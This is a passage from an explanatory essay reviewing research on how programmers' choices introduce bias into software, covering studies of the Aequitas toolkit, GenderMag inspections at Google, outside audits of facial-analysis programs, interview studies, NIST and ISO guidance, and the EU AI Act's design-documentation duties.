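|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practices followed, out of 12 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 8.2 |
| Ratio of false discovery rates | 2.05 | 1.65 | 2.45 | 1.18 |
| Accuracy | 59% | 60% | 61% | 58% |
| Mental demand, from 0 to 7 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

None of the twelve participants audited their model for bias in the first session, which may be the study's most useful result. In the second session, four of the six who read a story did so, as did all six who used Aequitas. But Aequitas is a tool for auditing bias, so anyone who uses it is almost certain to meet that item on the list. Other items, such as tuning a model's settings, are good practice even when fairness is not a concern.

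The improvement in fairness after the story could easily be due to chance. Dong and colleagues report a p-value of 0.11, which matches a one-sided test, but a two-sided test would give about 0.21. The improvement with Aequitas was statistically significant, though practice may explain some of it, since everybody worked without help first. Both groups had the same practice, so comparing their improvements avoids this problem. The ratio fell by 1.27 with Aequitas and by 0.40 with the story, which favours the toolkit, but each group had only six people.

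Dong and colleagues write that the models maintained their accuracy, but by their own estimate the study had only a 17% chance of detecting a medium-sized change. The accuracy figures are also strangely low. In the standard versions of these datasets, a program that gave everyone the more common answer would be right about 70% of the time on the credit records and 76% on the census records. Either the researchers changed the data or the measure, or the models were poor, and a model is much easier to make fair when it doesn't have to be accurate.

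The story may have worked as a hint, as the philosopher's love of balance did in the letter puzzle. Programmers whose instructions describe unfair offers to women can reasonably infer that the client wants them to check how the model treats women. That doesn't matter if the aim is a fairer program, but simply asking programmers to check might work just as well.

### What programmers intend to do

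A larger experiment tested whether programmers' sense of responsibility affects what they plan to do about bias. Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *'It wasn't me'*, randomly assigned 263 programmers in the United States to read one of two texts, both presented as the views of leading experts. One said that individual programmers share responsibility for combating bias in AI, and the other said that they don't. The programmers then rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with nine statements such as "I will take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalized groups."

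The average was 5.36 after the first text and 4.72 after the second. The programmers also answered four questions about whether society should try to make groups more equal. Román Almánzar and colleagues split them at the median:

| Programmer's view of equality between groups | Text denying responsibility | Text asserting responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| More favourable | 5.61 | 5.70 |
| Less favourable | 3.71 | 5.02 |

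The text made a large difference only to programmers who were less favourable to equality. This is encouraging, because a training course would most need to persuade them. However, the median score was 2.5 on a scale where 7 means the strongest opposition to equality, so many people in the "less favourable" half still leaned towards it. The programmers also answered the questions about equality after reading the text, which could have influenced their answers.

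There was also no neutral text for comparison, so we can't rule out that reading that bias wasn't their job made programmers less willing to correct it, while the other text had no effect. If so, a company would need to avoid telling programmers that fairness is somebody else's problem, but lecturing them on responsibility might add little.

The bigger limitation is that the participants wrote no code. It is easy to agree that programmers should fight bias after reading that experts expect them to. A programmer who sincerely agrees may still not think of people who share a phone, or may notice the problem only an hour before a deadline. Dong and colleagues' participants said the story motivated them, but its effect on their models was uncertain.

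### Using the program as somebody else

Structured inspection doesn't require programmers to change their attitudes. In GenderMag, the best-studied method of this kind, a team goes through a task one step at a time and asks whether a fictional user would know what to do. One such user, "Abi", avoids risk, is less confident with computers and prefers step-by-step guidance, while another, "Tim", is confident and learns by experimenting. These traits reflect average differences between women and men, though plenty of men resemble Abi. According to *Engineering Gender-Inclusivity into Software* (2019), developers who don't use the method tend to design for Tim.

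Most of the evidence for GenderMag came from small studies by its creators' university until Murphy-Hill, Elizondo and colleagues tested it at Google in *GenderMag Improves Discoverability in the Field, Especially for Women* (2024). Engineers there review each other's code in an internal program that lets a reviewer propose an exact change instead of describing it. The button for this feature was in an unexpected place and had a cryptic pencil icon. After a GenderMag inspection, the team redesigned the feature, which the researchers summarized as copying a button and adding some text.

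They compared 21,109 people who started using the old version with 31,646 who started with the new one. Because many people had not found the feature by the end of the study, they used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. It estimates how quickly each group finds the feature compared with men using the old version:

relative rate = e^β

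With the old version, women found the feature at an estimated rate 18% lower than men's (β = −0.198, relative rate 0.82). With the redesign, men's rate was 2.37 times that of men using the old version (β = 0.862), and women's was 2.40 times that baseline (β = 0.877). The redesign therefore closed the gap, and women's rate rose by a factor of 2.40 / 0.82 ≈ 2.9.

The two groups used the program in different years, so something besides the redesign could have helped. Murphy-Hill and colleagues checked whether new engineers' training had started to recommend the feature and found no sign that it had. An ordinary usability inspection might also have found the hidden button, in which case the personas added little. The researchers argue that the problem was obvious only in retrospect, and point out that GitHub's version of the feature is just as hard to find. The GitHub example shows how easily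 designers miss such a problem, but it doesn't show that they need personas to find it.

Counts of the problems that teams find are weaker evidence. In *How Gender Biased Tools Shape Newcomer Experiences in OSS Projects*, software professionals inspected open-source projects and found gender bias in 73% of the barriers they identified for newcomers. But the method treats a problem as gendered if it involves one of Abi's traits, so a high percentage is partly a result of how the personas work.

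Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues (2025), in *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs*, studied three teams building AI products (a game and two farming tools). The teams found 83 problems with how the products presented the AI's output and fixed 47 of them. In a test of the game with 69 people, those who used the improved version understood the AI's reasoning better but were no better at predicting its next move.

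In five sessions with the original method, no team considered that a user might not believe the AI. Teams considered this only after the researchers added a question about it. One developer then admitted, "The assumption is that you believe me." People tend to answer the questions on a form, so a good form can correct an oversight that a whole team shares.

These studies concern whether people can find and understand features, not whether a program gives them loans. The bank could adapt the method by inventing an applicant called García who shares a phone with her father and has never had a credit card. If the team submits her application, the form will reject her surname at the first step. But the method can't protect people whose circumstances the programmers don't think of.

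### Reviewers and outsiders

At Google, at least one other employee generally has to review a change before it enters a product. Reviewers at a bank could easily spot a line that gives points for being male, but they would find it harder to notice that a query leaves out applicants without a card, because nothing on the screen looks wrong. A reviewer with the same background as the programmer may also share the assumption that led to the omission. The committee that reviewed the St George's admissions program saw nothing wrong with it, but Collier exposed the problem by changing two answers.

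Testing by outsiders has a better record. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), those programs' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Two companies not included in the first test had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. The companies that improved may have fixed their data rather than their programmers' choices, but an outside tester doesn't need to know which caused the errors.

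### Fairness without an owner

Companies could already use most of these remedies. To find out what companies do in practice, Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 people who work on AI, most of them in small or medium-sized teams. The interviewees discussed projects across 23 countries, too many for the study to compare one country with another.

Ten of the 26 said their organisation had no official documentation of fairness requirements, and some relied on conversations in meetings. Eleven used shared platforms such as Google Drive or Jira, a program for tracking tasks. Only four said managers helped to interpret the requirements, while nine mentioned technical or subject experts. In many teams, whoever writes the code probably makes the decisions that a manager should make.

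Twelve participants in a study by Boufaied and colleagues defined fairness in terms of data quality and its effect on results. One said that a model trained on Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%. People who think this way will look for missing groups in the dataset but may never ask whether the program predicts the right thing. The researchers also found that fairness is often a lower priority than accuracy, deadlines and missing features.

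The interviews may make practice look somewhat better than it is. When participants didn't know what fairness meant, the interviewers explained it and gave an example, help that programmers don't get on an ordinary working day. Participants' answers improved after the explanation.

### Standards and the law

Official guidance recognises the programmer's role. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published Special Publication 1270, on managing bias in AI, in March 2022. It divides bias into systemic, statistical and human bias, and its examples of human bias include anchoring, availability and confirmation bias. It also warns that being aware of a bias doesn't ensure control over it, which fits the disappointing results of reminders.

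ISO/IEC TR 24027, a non-binding 2021 technical report from two international standards bodies, treats human cognitive biases, data and engineering decisions as separate sources of bias. It covers biased requirements and hand-written rules as well as the choice of features and algorithms.

The European Union's AI Act is binding and covers some design choices as well as data. It classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless the software is used to detect fraud. As adopted in 2024, Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to manage their datasets properly, including the "relevant design choices" and their assumptions about what the data measure. Annex IV requires them to document the system's main design choices, the reasons for them and what the system optimises. A bank's developer would therefore have to explain in writing why the model was designed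 to predict repayment, and perhaps why it treats a blank credit history as bad.

However, a developer can write a plausible reason for a bad choice. Article 10's duty to examine possible biases concerns datasets, so a badly chosen target or cut-off would mainly come under the general duty to manage risks. The Act also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, so it doesn't cover the form that rejects García and probably wouldn't cover the St George's program. Ordinary discrimination law could still apply to both.

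These duties have not yet taken effect, so nobody can measure yet whether they make programs fairer. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for uses such as credit scoring. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the new date is August 2028. The duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight did not change. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the amendments mainly delayed its requirements.

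### The case for diverse teams

Many people would start by hiring a wider range of programmers. Murphy-Hill and colleagues make a common argument for this: software teams include relatively few women, so problems that mainly affect women are more likely to go unnoticed. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women write less biased programs than men. They did find that a man's program and a woman's program made less similar errors than two programs by people of the same gender, so averaging their predictions could improve accuracy without removing a bias they share.

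A team might also benefit in a way that the experiment couldn't detect, because it compared individual engineers' programs. On a real team, one person who notices a problem can fix it for everyone. If the members notice independently, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ is the first member's chance of noticing, and so on. Suppose each of five engineers has a 5% chance of realising that some families share a phone. The team has a 23% chance of catching the bad rule. If somebody who grew up in such a family, and has a 40% chance, replaces one of them, the team's chance rises to 51%. Unlike averaging, this can remove an error that all the other programmers would have made.

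Those numbers are invented, and the argument assumes that the person speaks up and that the others listen. The benefit also depends on the kind of diversity. A woman who took the same university course as her male colleagues may know no more than they do about sharing a phone. All three of Anderson and colleagues' teams included men and women, and none considered a user who doubted the AI until a question prompted them. Three teams are too few to settle the matter, but their results suggest that a mixed team still needs a good method.

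A company can get some of the benefit of recruiting programmers more widely by paying a varied group of people to test its program. This is quicker than changing who works there, though testers usually arrive after the team has chosen the target and the data. Wider recruitment also has good reasons unrelated to bias in software, such as giving more people a fair chance at well-paid work.
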